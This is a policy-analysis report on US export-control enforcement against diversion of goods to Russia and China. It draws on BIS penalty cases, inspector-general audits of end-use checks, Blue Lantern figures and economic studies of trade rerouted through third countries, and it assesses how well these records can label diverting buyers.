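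The larger problem is that BIS often leaves out the route. Its entry for the Indium Corporation, an American materials company, mentions only exports of solder to Russia. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Imposes $180,000 Mitigated Penalty Against Indium Corporation* (2024) names two companies with Polish and German legal forms among the parties to the sales, and reports that the parties had helped with hundreds of shipments of Western electronics to Russia. The count of two orders out of 12 is therefore a minimum. To measure how common third-country routes are, a researcher would have to read the charging papers in every case.

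### Distributors, forwarders and affiliates

Integra Technologies, a California company that makes transistors for radar and avionics, sold about $6.7 million of goods to eight Russian users between February and October 2023. The sales went through two distributors, and foreign freight forwarders handled the shipping. The case resembles diversion by intermediaries, except that Integra knew the goods were going to Russia because it required its distributors to name the final customer and country with each order, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Settlement Agreement* with the company.

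On February 24, 2023, BIS added 322 tariff codes, including the one for Integra's transistors, to the list of goods that need a licence for Russia. Integra had no procedure for following such changes and missed this one. The first unlawful sale came about three days later. BIS does not accuse the distributors of hiding anything from Integra, so a dataset that labelled them as diverters because of this case would be wrong.

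The Andritz case is closer to the behaviour that a seller wants to predict, because a real foreign recipient passed goods to another country without the licence they needed. The American company shipped plates for paper-pulp machines to its German affiliate, Andritz Fiedler, which sold them on to Russia. Akin's *New Updates for 30-Jul-2025* (2025) lists 36 shipments worth about $3.2 million between May 2023 and February 2024. Here too, the licence requirement was only days old when the violations began. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Fines US Industrial Supplier for Exports to Russia Without License* (2025) reports that BIS had "no evidence" that the plates were for Russia's military. The case is weak evidence about how an independent distributor would behave, since the seller and the reseller belonged to the same group.

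In its *Order Temporarily Denying Export Privileges* (2025), published in the Federal Register, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) alleges deliberate evasion by Gordei, a Belarusian national who ran a freight forwarding company in Florida. BIS alleges that he told parties in Russia and Türkiye how to get around US controls and that he falsified shipping documents. The order also covers companies in Uzbekistan and Russia. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Denial Order Targets Florida Freight Forwarder, Others Exporting to Russia* (2025) put the value of the goods at more than $1 million. BIS can issue this type of emergency order, initially for 180 days, without first proving a violation at a hearing, so the foreign companies should count as suspected diverters until a court or a settlement establishes more.

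In a newer case, the seller could see the warning signs itself. Container Manufacturing Ltd agreed in August 2026 to pay $1 million over exports to Russia. According to Global Sanctions' *BIS reaches settlement agreement with Container Manufacturing Ltd over unlawful exports* (2026), the company had named a distributor as the "direct consumer" and had taken payment from a distributor in a third country on behalf of the Russian customer. Unlike the suppliers in the Houston chip-smuggling case, Container Manufacturing received the unusual payment directly.

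### The large semiconductor settlements

The biggest penalties of 2025 and early 2026 went to established companies that sell to the chip industry. Of these, only the Cadence settlement falls in fiscal 2025. The Exyte and Applied Materials settlements came a few months later, so the counts above exclude them.

Between September 2015 and September 2020, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary made 56 sales and loans, worth about $45 million, to Central South CAD Center, the alias of a listed Chinese military university. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* reports that the address in Cadence's customer database, 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, does not exist, but that 54 Deya Road is on the university's campus. BIS added two other Deya Road addresses to the university's listing in June 2019, so from then on a screening system that allowed for spelling mistakes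 might have flagged the account. A search for the customer's name would have found nothing, because BIS did not list the alias until June 2022.

Some of Cadence's staff knew who the customer was. According to the US Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, the subsidiary's employees installed hardware on the campus, and its head of sales told colleagues to use the university's name only in Chinese characters. Employees also kept the connection from the company's compliance staff. After its lawyers stopped the sales, Cadence let the customer transfer its contracts to Phytium, a chip designer that shared personnel with the customer. The customer had bought from Cadence since 2002, so a check for newly founded companies or first-time buyers would not have flagged it.

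Applied Materials itself chose to ship through a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* traces the shipments from a plant in Gloucester, Massachusetts, to the company's South Korean subsidiary and then to SMIC, China's leading chip foundry. The machines were ion implanters, which fire charged particles into silicon to change its electrical properties. After SMIC ordered a machine, the Gloucester plant built part of it and sent nearly all the remaining parts to South Korea, where workers finished and tested the machine. Some modules were stored there without further work.

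The company had started planning this arrangement in spring 2020, before BIS restricted sales to SMIC. When BIS sent a letter imposing a licence requirement that September, a manager told staff to "go into hyper drive" on South Korea. Between March 2021 and June 2022 the company reexported equipment for 54 machines, and it attempted two more shipments outside those dates. The $252 million penalty was based on the total value of these 56 transactions, about $126 million.

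Applied Materials had requested more than 1,100 BIS licences, and its software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC. Staff manually overrode the block when a machine passed a checklist for "substantial transformation", a customs-law test they had wrongly applied.

The German engineering company Exyte settled for $1.5 million over sales made within China. Its Shanghai subsidiary arranged for local distributors to supply 884 items, nearly all of them flowmeters and pressure transmitters, to a SMIC plant in Beijing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH* values the items at about $2.9 million. The subsidiary knew that SMIC was the end user but did not realise that US rules applied when one company in China supplied another.

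Smaller firms made similar sales with fewer safeguards. Coastal, which makes brushes for chip production, sold about $400,000 worth of them to two SMIC companies, mostly through distributors. Mondaq's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer That Exported EAR99 Technology* reports that BIS alleged Coastal had no formal export compliance procedures or did not know it needed a licence.

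Having a compliance department does not reliably predict whether a company will break the rules. Cadence employees hid the customer from their compliance department, and the one at Applied Materials approved the shipments. Large firms may appear more often in the settlements because they make more sales and keep the records that investigators need, so the settlements don't show that large firms are riskier than small ones.

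These cases have a more serious limitation for predicting what a foreign buyer will do, because the companies at the centre of them, apart from the university's front, are sellers and their own subsidiaries. SMIC received goods it had openly ordered and is not accused of passing them on. The settlements are good evidence of how a seller's controls fail, but they include almost no independent foreign recipients whose later conduct could be used to train a model.

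### How a case gets into the record

Many settlements begin when a company reports itself, as Integra, Andritz, Exyte and Bosch did. Cadence did not report itself, and prosecutors counted that against it.

Companies that disclose their violations seem to pay much smaller penalties. Integra, Andritz and Exyte each agreed to pay about half the value of the goods, whereas Applied Materials paid twice the value and Cadence's civil penalty was slightly more than twice. The legal maximum for Integra's 94 violations was at least $34 million, about ten times what it agreed to pay. These are only a few cases, and the violations differed in seriousness. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Imposes Penalty Against Integra Technologies, Inc. for Unlicensed Shipments* (2024) that disclosure brought "a significant reduction" for Integra.

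The discount appeals most to a company that has made a mistake and expects to stay in business. A trader in Dubai or Kuala Lumpur who bought goods to resell them illegally has little reason to report himself to BIS. Settlements therefore probably overrepresent honest errors by Western firms and underrepresent planned diversions by foreign buyers. Exyte's penalty might also make some firms hesitate to come forward. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke stressed that BIS imposed the penalty despite Exyte's disclosure, the low-technology goods and the distance between Exyte and the distributors.

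BIS also collects tips through a website and a telephone hotline, and an anonymous tip led to Singapore's AI-server case. It is hard to know how many American cases start with a tip, because settlements can omit any mention of an informant.

Investigators' priorities also affect which cases enter the record. Kharon, a company that sells data for screening business partners, noted that almost every case in a recent run of chip-industry enforcement involved SMIC. Some concentration is expected because SMIC is a large customer. But an agency that starts from a well-known listed buyer and traces its suppliers will mostly find companies that sold to that buyer, and is less likely to find an obscure reseller whose customers appear on no list.

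Much of BIS's work does not appear on the public lists. In fiscal 2025 it issued 455 warning letters, detained 705 shipments and seized 232, but it published only these totals, without names or routes. The underlying case files could include many more foreign intermediaries than the settlements do, along with some false alarms.

Even the cases that BIS publishes come out late, as the table shows for the five companies above with known dates. For Cadence, the table uses the dates of the sales and loans to the alias, and for Applied Materials, the dates of the completed reexports.

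| Company | Route | Period of shipments | Date of order | Years from first shipment to order | Years from last shipment to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integra | US, distributors, Russia | February to October 2023 | December 2024 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Andritz | US, Germany, Russia | May 2023 to February 2024 | July 2025 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Exyte | Within China | March 2021 to March 2022 | January 2026 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
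| Applied Materials | US, South Korea, China | March 2021 to June 2022 | February 2026 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Cadence | To and within China | September 2015 to September 2020 | July 2025 | 9.8 | 4.9 |

The chip-industry cases took roughly four to five years to resolve after the last shipment. The two Russia cases took less than two, probably because the companies reported themselves promptly and the facts were simple. Exyte also reported itself, but its case took longer, so disclosure alone doesn't guarantee speed. In Cadence's case, the Commerce Department sent a subpoena in February 2021 and the Justice Department sent one in November 2023, according to *Top US Chip Design Software Maker Fined $140 Mil*. Cadence also agreed to pause the limitation period.

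At that pace, a settlement over a complicated chip sale made in 2025 might not appear until 2029 or 2030. A model trained on today's penalties is therefore trained mostly on decisions made before 2024, under different rules and for different goods. Recent buyers need a separate "not yet known" label, because labelling them honest would train the model to treat whatever is new about them as safe.

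### The rise in indictments

BIS reported 162 indictments in calendar 2025, up 45% from 112 in 2024. It also reported that civil and criminal penalties had risen from about $16 million to $324 million. BIS attributes the change to stronger enforcement, so these increases do not necessarily show that diversion is growing.

Dollar totals are a particularly poor measure because single cases dominate them. The Cadence case accounts for 88% of the $108 million in civil penalties for fiscal 2025. Without it, the total is under $13 million, close to the $10 million that BIS reported for calendar 2024. A fraud case over helicopters in the Philippines, unrelated to diversion, produced 86% of the year's forfeitures.

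The totals also overstate what companies paid. BIS and the Justice Department each credited Cadence for part of what it paid the other, but the BIS totals include both fines in full. The US Department of Commerce (2026) used the same totals in testimony to Congress to argue that enforcement brings in far more than its $87 million budget.

Indictment counts are less sensitive to one large case, but a rise in them, as with the AI-server prosecutions, does not necessarily mean more diversion. If there were 1,000 schemes each year and one indictment for each scheme charged, raising the share charged from 11.2% to 16.2% would produce the whole increase, from 112 to 162 indictments.

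Some evidence suggests that the share could have risen. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. About 60% of the extra money came in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and BIS put much of it into carrying out and enforcing the new controls on Russia. An investigator hired then could easily have had a first major case ready for prosecutors in 2025. A joint strike force of BIS, the Justice Department and other agencies also expanded from 14 to 17 locations during 2024. Gregory Dunlap, who used to run BIS's Los Angeles field office, told Export Compliance Daily that more funding could let the agency work faster and investigate more exporters.

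Changes in the law can raise the number of offences even if trade stays the same. The tariff-code rule that Integra broke did not cover its transistors until February 24, 2023, after which each shipment to the same customers was a violation. The Russia controls of 2022 and 2023 similarly restricted thousands of ordinary products, and some of the resulting cases would have reached prosecutors by 2025.

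Diversion may well have grown too. The Russia controls and the October 2022 chip rules gave smugglers new reasons to reroute goods, and the AI-server cases show that some people responded. But given the delay between offense and indictment, indictments in 2025 would partly reflect growth in 2022 and 2023, and would be weak evidence of whether diversion was still increasing by then.

Criminal enforcement of export controls may not have increased at all. The Volkov Law Group's *Trade Enforcement* called 2025 a slower year than 2024 for criminal cases and attributed this to the change of administration. It covered sanctions and export controls, while the BIS figure may also include gun smuggling and stolen goods, as the list of convictions does. If firearms made up the same share of the new indictments as of the convictions, about 70 of the 162 would be firearms cases, and a campaign against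 gun trafficking to Mexico could explain much of the rise. BIS could clear this up by publishing the type of goods and the date of the first shipment for each indictment, and the number of investigations it opened each year.

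## Inspections of foreign buyers

Unlike court cases and penalties, inspections provide a record of ordinary buyers, because BIS officials visit many foreign companies that nobody has charged with an offence, and most of them pass. But the record's usefulness depends on which companies BIS chooses to visit and how accurately it rates them.

### How an end-use check works

BIS makes most of its end-use checks after shipment, to see whether the goods are where they should be, and a few before it decides on a licence, to see whether the proposed buyer is genuine. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which concerns goods that might reach Russia or Belarus, divides the process into five steps.

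1. **Targeting.** An export compliance specialist at BIS searches shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky shipments or buyers, and proposes a check. BIS refuses licences to send sensitive goods to Russia, so specialists look mainly for goods that might get there through another country.
2. **Scheduling.** The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the inspector arranges the visit with the US embassy.
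3. **Inspection.** The inspector goes to the site, tries to account for the goods, collects evidence and recommends a rating.
4. **Documentation.** The specialist enters the result in BIS's case database, and a supervisor decides the final rating.
5. **Reporting.** If the buyer did not pass, the specialist adds it to an internal watch list. The specialist may also have to open an investigative lead or nominate the company for the public Unverified List.

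A favorable rating means the buyer is using the goods as the licence and the regulations allow. An unfavorable rating means the inspector found signs of a breach, such as unauthorised use or diversion to someone else. A check is unverified if the inspector could not complete it, for example because the company refused to cooperate, had no office at its address or could not account for the goods.

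Most inspectors are export control officers, who live abroad and cover a group of countries. BIS had 11 of them in fiscal 2022 and 2023. It sends pairs of agents from the United States to countries the officers don't cover, and they make 25 to 30 checks in a week, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). BIS occasionally asks a diplomat to make the visit.

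### Results for Russia and Belarus

The inspector general's auditors counted 676 checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023 that were listed in BIS's database as mainly about Russia or Belarus. The table shows the ratings and three ways to calculate a failure rate from them.

| | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 143 | 401 | 544 |
| Unfavorable | 2 | 36 | 38 |
| Unverified | 29 | 65 | 94 |
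| All checks | 174 | 502 | 676 |
| Unfavorable, share of all checks | 1.1% | 7.2% | 5.6% |
| Unfavorable, share of completed checks | 1.4% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Unfavorable or unverified, share of all checks | 17.8% | 20.1% | 19.5% |

The 6.5% figure leaves out the 94 unverified checks, while the 19.5% figure counts them all as failures. Neither is quite right. One unverified company, supposedly based in Hong Kong, did not answer BIS's request and had no premises there, so it looks like a shell company. Others may have been real businesses that an inspector could not get into. Unverified checks outnumber unfavorable ones by more than two to one, so the true failure rate even for these 676 checks depends mostly on companies about which BIS learned little.

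In its reply to the auditors, BIS cited the highest figure. It wrote that "almost 20 percent" of the checks were non-favorable, which it defined as unfavorable or unverified, and offered this as proof that the checks work. The auditors' summary of the reply changed "non-favorable" to "unfavorable", so anyone who relies on the summary will think BIS found signs of violations about three and a half times as often as it did.

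A company can also get an unfavorable rating without diverting goods, for example by giving false information or by using the goods in a forbidden way at its own site. So 5.6% is not a minimum for the rate of diversion among the companies visited.

The unfavorable share rose more than sixfold between the two years. Diversion may well have grown as traders adapted to the main Russia controls, which began in February 2022, almost five months into fiscal 2022. But specialists may also have become better at picking targets.

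### How BIS chose its targets

None of the three percentages is the share of all US exports that buyers divert, because BIS did not choose the shipments at random. Suppose that 2% of all buyers divert goods and that specialists pick diverters three times as often as chance would. Inspectors would then find diversion at 6% of the companies they visit. If the specialists picked no better than chance, the same 6% would mean that 6% of all buyers divert goods. Estimating the share of all buyers who divert goods therefore requires knowing how good the specialists are at choosing, and the audit suggests that nobody knows how good they are.

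The auditors interviewed the eight specialists who chose the Russia and Belarus checks. BIS has guidelines on which transactions to treat as high-risk, but most of the eight did not say they used them, and one was not familiar with them. Some looked into whether the parties to a shipment had a history of violations, while others did not describe doing so consistently. None did a formal risk assessment. A senior official compared searching the millions of shipping records to "finding a needle in a haystack", and the specialists did it largely by hand, with spreadsheets.

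One specialist searched for transactions that were 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. If the second specialist's targets failed more often, the reason might only be that the buyers had held the goods longer.

Survey researchers can correct for an uneven sample if they know how likely each member was to be chosen. That correction was not possible here because the specialists kept no record of the analysis behind their choices. The inspector general had already reported inconsistent selection in 2020, and BIS responded with guides that explained how to enter data but not how to find risky shipments.

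A sample picked for suspicion may not overstate the problem, because it may include few buyers from countries where diversion is suspected. Staff of the 2024 Senate inquiry found that four American chipmakers' combined exports to Armenia and Georgia nearly doubled between 2021 and 2022. By 2023, exports to Armenia were almost 12 times their 2021 level. Press reports had already named both countries as places where companies were helping Russia get American chips. Yet BIS made only five checks in Armenia during fiscal 2022 and 2023, and none in Georgia.

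BIS told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that it could visit countries outside its officers' territories only every two to three years, which the subcommittee's majority staff blamed on BIS's budget. The checks may therefore have concentrated on suspicious buyers in countries that inspectors could easily visit, and largely missed some of the places where rerouting was most likely. If so, the percentages could be too high or too low for exports as a whole.

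BIS told the Senate subcommittee that it made 1,304 checks related to Russian diversion over the same two years, almost twice the 676 counted in the audit. The most likely explanation is that the auditors counted only checks mainly about Russia or Belarus, while BIS included others with some connection to Russia. If so, the audit omits the ratings of more than 600 checks, and including them could change the failure rate considerably.

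### How a favorable rating can be wrong

An inspector sees a company on one day. In the invented example, the Malaysian company stored a server for three months before selling it to Shenzhen. An inspector who came after two months would have found the server in place and could have rated the check favorable. A favorable rating is therefore much weaker evidence about what happens after the visit than about what happened before it.

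A researcher would need to know how long the buyer had held the goods to judge how informative a passed check is, but BIS's database makes this hard to determine. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a study of firearms exports, found that the database records when a supervisor opened and closed each check but not when the visit took place. BIS therefore cannot easily tell whether officials carry out post-shipment checks within 60 days of the request, as it wants them to.

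Inspectors can also be deceived, as they allegedly were with replica servers in the Super Micro case. Because BIS often has to announce its visits in advance, a dishonest company may have time to prepare.

Some checks are not meant to identify the final user. BIS can inspect any party to a sale, including a freight forwarder. GAO notes that a check on a forwarder might confirm that it is passing the goods on properly without establishing where they ended up. A forwarder could therefore pass its check even if the company it delivers to resells all the goods to China. Forwarders received the AI servers in the ALX Solutions case.

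The evidence behind the ratings is also of uncertain quality. The auditors reviewed 157 files from the Russia and Belarus checks. In 111 of them, the database lacked shipping records or other evidence from the visit. When asked, specialists produced more documents for 79 of these, but for seven checks they could find nothing, not even the inspector's trip report. Supervisors had often set the final rating from a summary of the trip, without seeing the photographs, emails or shipping papers.

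These findings mostly concern companies that did not pass. The 157 files covered all 132 unfavorable and unverified checks but only 25 of the 544 favorable ones, and the auditors picked those 25 by judgement. The audit therefore does not establish how well the evidence supports favorable ratings in general, which a researcher would rely on to identify honest buyers.

If all 38 unfavorable ratings were for diversion, and inspectors caught only half of the diverters whose checks they completed, there would be 76 diverters among the 582 completed checks, or 13%. Counting all 94 unverified companies as diverters too would bring the total to 170 of 676, or 25%. The one-half is invented, since nobody has measured how often inspectors miss diversion, but the example shows that 19.5% is not a maximum, even for the companies BIS visited.

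### Checks in China and Hong Kong

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's second audit, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026), covers checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong. It counted 642 such checks over five fiscal years, compared with about 9.35 million exports.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment checks approved | Exports per check |
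|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | about 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | about 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | about 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | about 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | about 10,300 |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 | about 14,600 |

The auditors correctly describe this coverage as less than 1%, but it is also less than 0.01%. When they made a similar comparison in the Russia audit, BIS objected that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction or, like farm products, pose little risk. This is a fair objection to using all exports as the denominator, but even if only one in every hundred exports to China had been worth checking, BIS would have selected fewer than 0.7% of those.

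The auditors also found 99 approved checks still open in the database months or years later. Officials had never carried out 23 of them, which concerned goods worth about $1.75 million. Most of the other 76 visits had happened, but specialists had not submitted the results for a supervisor's approval. Half of these had been open for more than a year, and eight for at least two years. BIS guidance allows ten days after a favorable visit and five after any other. According to the auditors, BIS's management learned of the problem from them. The database sends no reminders, so supervisors have to look through the checks one by one.

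The audit does not give the ratings of the 642 checks, so a failure rate comparable to the one for Russia cannot be calculated for China. Such a rate would also measure a somewhat different risk, because these goods went openly to China. The main concern there is that a civilian buyer will hand them to a military user, not that a company in a third country will ship them to China.

### What BIS did with the results

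The result of an earlier check on a buyer is one of the few direct facts about its past conduct that officials could have at the time of a later sale. They can use it only if someone has recorded it, and both audits found that BIS was slow to record these results.

In the Russia and Belarus audit, specialists promptly added the companies to the watch list after only 26 of the 94 unverified checks. They took more than a year in 23 cases, including one that took 706 days, and had not added the companies at all in 15. They made 19 of the additions only after the auditors asked. Seven of the 38 unfavorable checks had no investigative lead, though BIS's guidelines require one. In the China audit, 13 checks with unsatisfactory results had not led to additions to the watch list, and five had not produced a required lead. BIS corrected these omissions after the auditors pointed them out.

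The watch list is internal, so a manufacturer cannot consult it. It flags companies named in licence applications, so it would have missed the many AI-server sales to Southeast Asia that needed no licence.

Sellers can see the Unverified List, but few of the companies that inspectors failed to verify ended up there. BIS listed no companies from the 29 unverified checks of fiscal 2022 and eight from the 65 of fiscal 2023. Listing is not mandatory, but specialists admitted that they should have nominated companies in 19 of these cases. BIS did not nominate the Hong Kong company with no premises, even though the inspector had recommended it. BIS attributed the lapses to staff turnover and a heavy workload at the height of the new Russia controls.

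When BIS follows up, the consequences can be serious. Export Compliance Daily's *Unverified List Updates* reports that BIS put 26 companies and people on the Entity List, some of them for failing to comply with end-use checks. But listing is so patchy that a researcher who treated every unlisted company as honest would misclassify many that did not pass their checks.

The auditors had also planned to assess how BIS prosecutes violations involving Russia and Belarus, but they dropped this because BIS had closed only seven of the 290 cases it opened in the period. They said a case usually takes four to five years to close.

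BIS accepted four of the six recommendations in the first audit and both in the second. It plans to write clearer procedures, train its staff and have supervisors monitor unfinished checks. It disputed the second audit's conclusion that it had not done enough about China, saying that inspections are only one part of enforcement. It also blamed the previous administration for the weaknesses.

BIS also refused to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, saying that a target would encourage staff to rush. The auditors replied that BIS already sets yearly targets for the number of checks. Their objection is reasonable, but more checks chosen in the same way would do little to show how common diversion is. Even a few random checks would be more useful for that.

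### Comparison with arms exports

The State Department runs a similar program for American arms, called Blue Lantern, and publishes the share of checks with unfavorable results. *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of the department's report by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, gives that share as 27% of the more than 350 cases closed in fiscal 2025. The year before, it was 36% (123 of 341). The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End Use Monitoring Report* gives 30% (67 of 226) for fiscal 2022.

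Much of the gap between these rates and the far lower 5.6% for Russia and Belarus comes from how the two programs label results. The State Department counts a company as unfavorable if it refuses to cooperate or if officials cannot confirm that it exists. BIS would usually call both unverified. The State Department's rates are fairly close to the nearest BIS equivalent, which is either the 19.5% for Russia and Belarus or the average of about 25% across all BIS checks that a BIS official gave the Senate subcommittee.

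Few of Blue Lantern's failed checks document diversion. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* lists 32 refusals to cooperate, 27 cases of damaging information about a foreign company and 11 of insecure storage in fiscal 2024. Only four cases involved unauthorised reexport or retransfer, about 1% of the cases closed. The true figure could be higher, because a company that has sold the goods on has good reason to refuse a visit. But Blue Lantern also checks some buyers before a licence is granted, when they have nothing to divert yet.

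The regional rates are too unstable to use as risk scores. In South and Central Asia, the share of checks with unfavorable results rose from 17% in fiscal 2024 to 50% in fiscal 2025. The region accounted for only 2% of the 292 checks begun in fiscal 2024, or about six, so one or two companies could change the rate substantially.

Blue Lantern does not sample at random either, because the law behind it calls for monitoring based on standards for identifying high-risk exports (Counsel Stack, *22 U.S.C. § 2785*).

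Firearms allow a rare comparison of the two departments' checks on similar goods, because responsibility for most non-automatic and semi-automatic guns moved from State to Commerce in 2020. GAO found that 73% of State's 376 firearms checks in fiscal 2017 to 2019 were favorable, compared with 92% of Commerce's 310 in fiscal 2021 to 2023. The categories of firearms were not identical, but buyers are unlikely to have become so much more honest in a few years. State made most of its checks before licensing and Commerce made most of its checks after shipment, which probably explains part of the gap. Pooling the two sets of results could therefore make a difference between the departments' checks look like a change in buyers' behavior.

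The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been making more checks. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) put the 2024 total at more than 1,440, in 60 countries. For fiscal 2025, BIS reported 1,840 checks in 73 countries, all but 54 of them after shipment. It did not publish the ratings, but if its earlier average of 25% still held, about 460 of those checks would have been unfavorable or unverified. BIS could publish the number of checks that received each rating without naming any companies.

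## Trade statistics that show rerouting

BIS makes fewer than 2,000 end-use checks a year, but customs services record nearly every declared shipment that crosses a border. Trade statistics can therefore show diversion of goods that no inspector checks. But governments mostly publish totals by country and product type, without naming the companies involved.

Economists have used these totals mainly to study Russia, because Western governments banned the sale of thousands of products to the country after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Analysts have since applied one of their methods to AI chips.

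### Mirror statistics and difference-in-differences

Two governments normally record the same shipment, one as an export and the other as an import. The two records, compared side by side, are called mirror statistics. Suppose Malaysia records $100 million of server exports to China in a year. If freight and insurance add 5%, China should record about $105 million of imports. If China records $160 million instead, $55 million is unexplained. Smuggling could be the reason, because an exporter who wants to hide a server from Malaysian customs may describe it as something else, while the Chinese importer has less reason to lie.

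Recorded exports can also exceed recorded imports. If Germany records $100 million of exports to Kyrgyzstan and Kyrgyzstan records only $60 million of imports from Germany, some of the goods may have ended up in another country.

Difference-in-differences compares how much trade in restricted goods grew from before a ban to after it with how much trade in unrestricted goods grew over the same period.

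| EU exports to a neighbour of Russia | Year before the ban | Year after the ban | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods banned for Russia | $100 million | $180 million | 80% |
| Other goods | $100 million | $120 million | 20% |

The neighbour's economy may be booming, which would raise its imports of everything. Its imports of other goods rose by 20%, which suggests that without the ban it would have bought about $120 million of the banned goods. It bought $180 million, or 50% more. This estimate is right only if imports of both groups of goods would have grown at the same rate without the ban, which economists test by checking whether they grew at similar rates before it.

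A further comparison, with EU exports to the rest of the world, can remove a worldwide trend. Suppose that, over the same period, those exports of the banned goods rose by 10% relative to other goods, perhaps because demand for electronics had picked up. Dividing 1.5 by 1.1 leaves extra growth of about 36% that is specific to the neighbour.

Neither method shows whether goods were resold. Some of the extra goods may have gone to Kazakh factories that used to buy Western machines from a distributor in Moscow and now import them directly.

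### Exports to Russia's neighbours

*The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) uses the records of countries that export to Russia, because Russia stopped publishing trade statistics after the sanctions began. It treats the EU and the UK as one exporter and covers monthly trade from January 2017 to December 2022. Goods are classified by six-digit product codes, which distinguish men's cotton shirts from synthetic ones.

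The economists focused mainly on Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross into Russia with few checks. They compared exports of sanctioned goods with exports of other goods, before and after the sanctions, both to these countries and to the rest of the world.

EU and UK exports to Russia fell by more than half, while exports to the three neighbours rose by 50% to 252%. Exports to Russia fell around 80% more steeply for sanctioned goods than for others, and exports of sanctioned goods to the neighbours rose by an extra 30%. Sanctioned and other goods had followed similar trends until March 2022, which makes it more likely that the sanctions caused the difference. The neighbours' exports to Russia also grew, especially in sanctioned goods.

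The additional sanctioned goods sent to the three neighbours were worth only about 10% of the fall in direct exports to Russia, because even a large percentage increase in a small country's imports replaces little of what Russia used to buy. But that share was still rising when the data ended, and it was already high for more than 200 products.

Some of the goods may never have reached the neighbours. A lorry from Poland to Kazakhstan can cross Russia and unload there, while EU records still list Kazakhstan as the destination. Chupilkin and colleagues found patterns consistent with this, which they call trade "lost in transit". A Kazakh company on the paperwork might have imported and resold the goods, or it might have been only a name on a form, like the Thai companies in the order for 750 AI servers.

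The economists found weaker signs of mislabelling. Dental x-ray machines could still go to Russia but non-medical x-ray machines could not, so an exporter might describe an industrial machine as a dental one. To look for such mislabelling, the economists tracked 1,379 unsanctioned product codes that closely resemble sanctioned ones.

The definition of sanctioned goods in these statistics is broad. It includes a whole product code even if the EU banned only some of the goods under it. Among sparkling wines, for example, the EU banned champagne but not prosecco. Some sales under existing contracts also remained legal for months. Some of the recorded trade in "sanctioned" goods was therefore legal.

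### Where the goods were made

Export records can suggest that goods went from Germany to Kazakhstan and that similar goods went from Kazakhstan to Russia, but they can't establish that these were the same goods. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) came closer to doing so with Russian customs data through December 2023, which include both where an item was shipped from and where it was made. A German pump that arrived from Kazakhstan would have Kazakhstan as its country of shipment and Germany as its country of origin.

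The team also compiled a list of the bans imposed by 35 countries, covering about 6,000 ten-digit product codes. The banned goods had made up 36% of Russia's imports by value before the war. Each government chose which products to ban, so the team could compare sales of a product from a country that had banned it with sales from one that had not.

Imports from countries that had banned the product fell by 55% relative to other imports, and by nearly 72% at the end of 2023. Imports of the same products from friendly countries such as China and Türkiye rose by nearly 150%. Almost all of that rise was in goods made outside the country that shipped them, and about two-thirds of it was in goods made in the sanctioning countries.

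Russia's imports of the sanctioned products from all sources fell by 27%. Egorov and colleagues conclude that rerouting made up for about half the loss. If two-thirds of the rerouted trade consisted of goods from sanctioning countries, very roughly a third of the lost trade was replaced by shipments that probably violated export controls.

Russian customs data might omit smuggled goods, in which case the true fall would be smaller than 27%. Two checks make this less likely. Other countries' export records show an even larger fall. Russian firms that had relied on the sanctioned imports also lost about 14% of their output compared with similar firms, which would be surprising if smuggled goods had replaced those imports.

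### Following one product through a third country

*EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) covers trade through the end of 2024, using annual figures from the United Nations trade database. Ito estimates that direct EU exports of sanctioned goods to Russia fell by 73%, to 27% of the level predicted from other trade (a coefficient of −1.307 on a logarithmic scale, where e^−1.307 ≈ 0.27). For the 50 product codes that matter most for weapons, the fall was 93%.

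Ito estimates that exports of sanctioned goods to Russia rose by 63% from the Caspian states (Azerbaijan, Iran and Kazakhstan), and the coefficients imply rises of about 45% from China, 84% from India and 88% from Türkiye. But EU exports of these goods to the same countries barely changed relative to EU exports elsewhere. The rise for the Caspian states was about 6% and only weakly significant.

Ito then tested whether the goods Türkiye exported to Russia were the same ones it had imported from the EU. Both flows could grow without any rerouting if, for example, Türkiye imported more German bearings for its own car factories and sold more Turkish-made bearings to Russia. If traders were rerouting EU goods, Turkish exports to Russia should have risen most for the products in which imports from the EU had risen most.

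Countries that imported more of a sanctioned product from the EU also exported more of it to Russia, but only slightly more. Most of Ito's coefficients are between 0.02 and 0.03, so if a country's imports of a product from the EU doubled, its exports of that product to Russia would rise by only about 2%. For the weapons-related codes, the estimates imply a rise of 5% or 6% for Türkiye and nearly 7% for India. The link is even weaker in dollars, because these countries mostly import more from the EU than they export to Russia. Ito concludes that Russia mainly switched to other suppliers and that the evidence of "roundabout" trade is limited.

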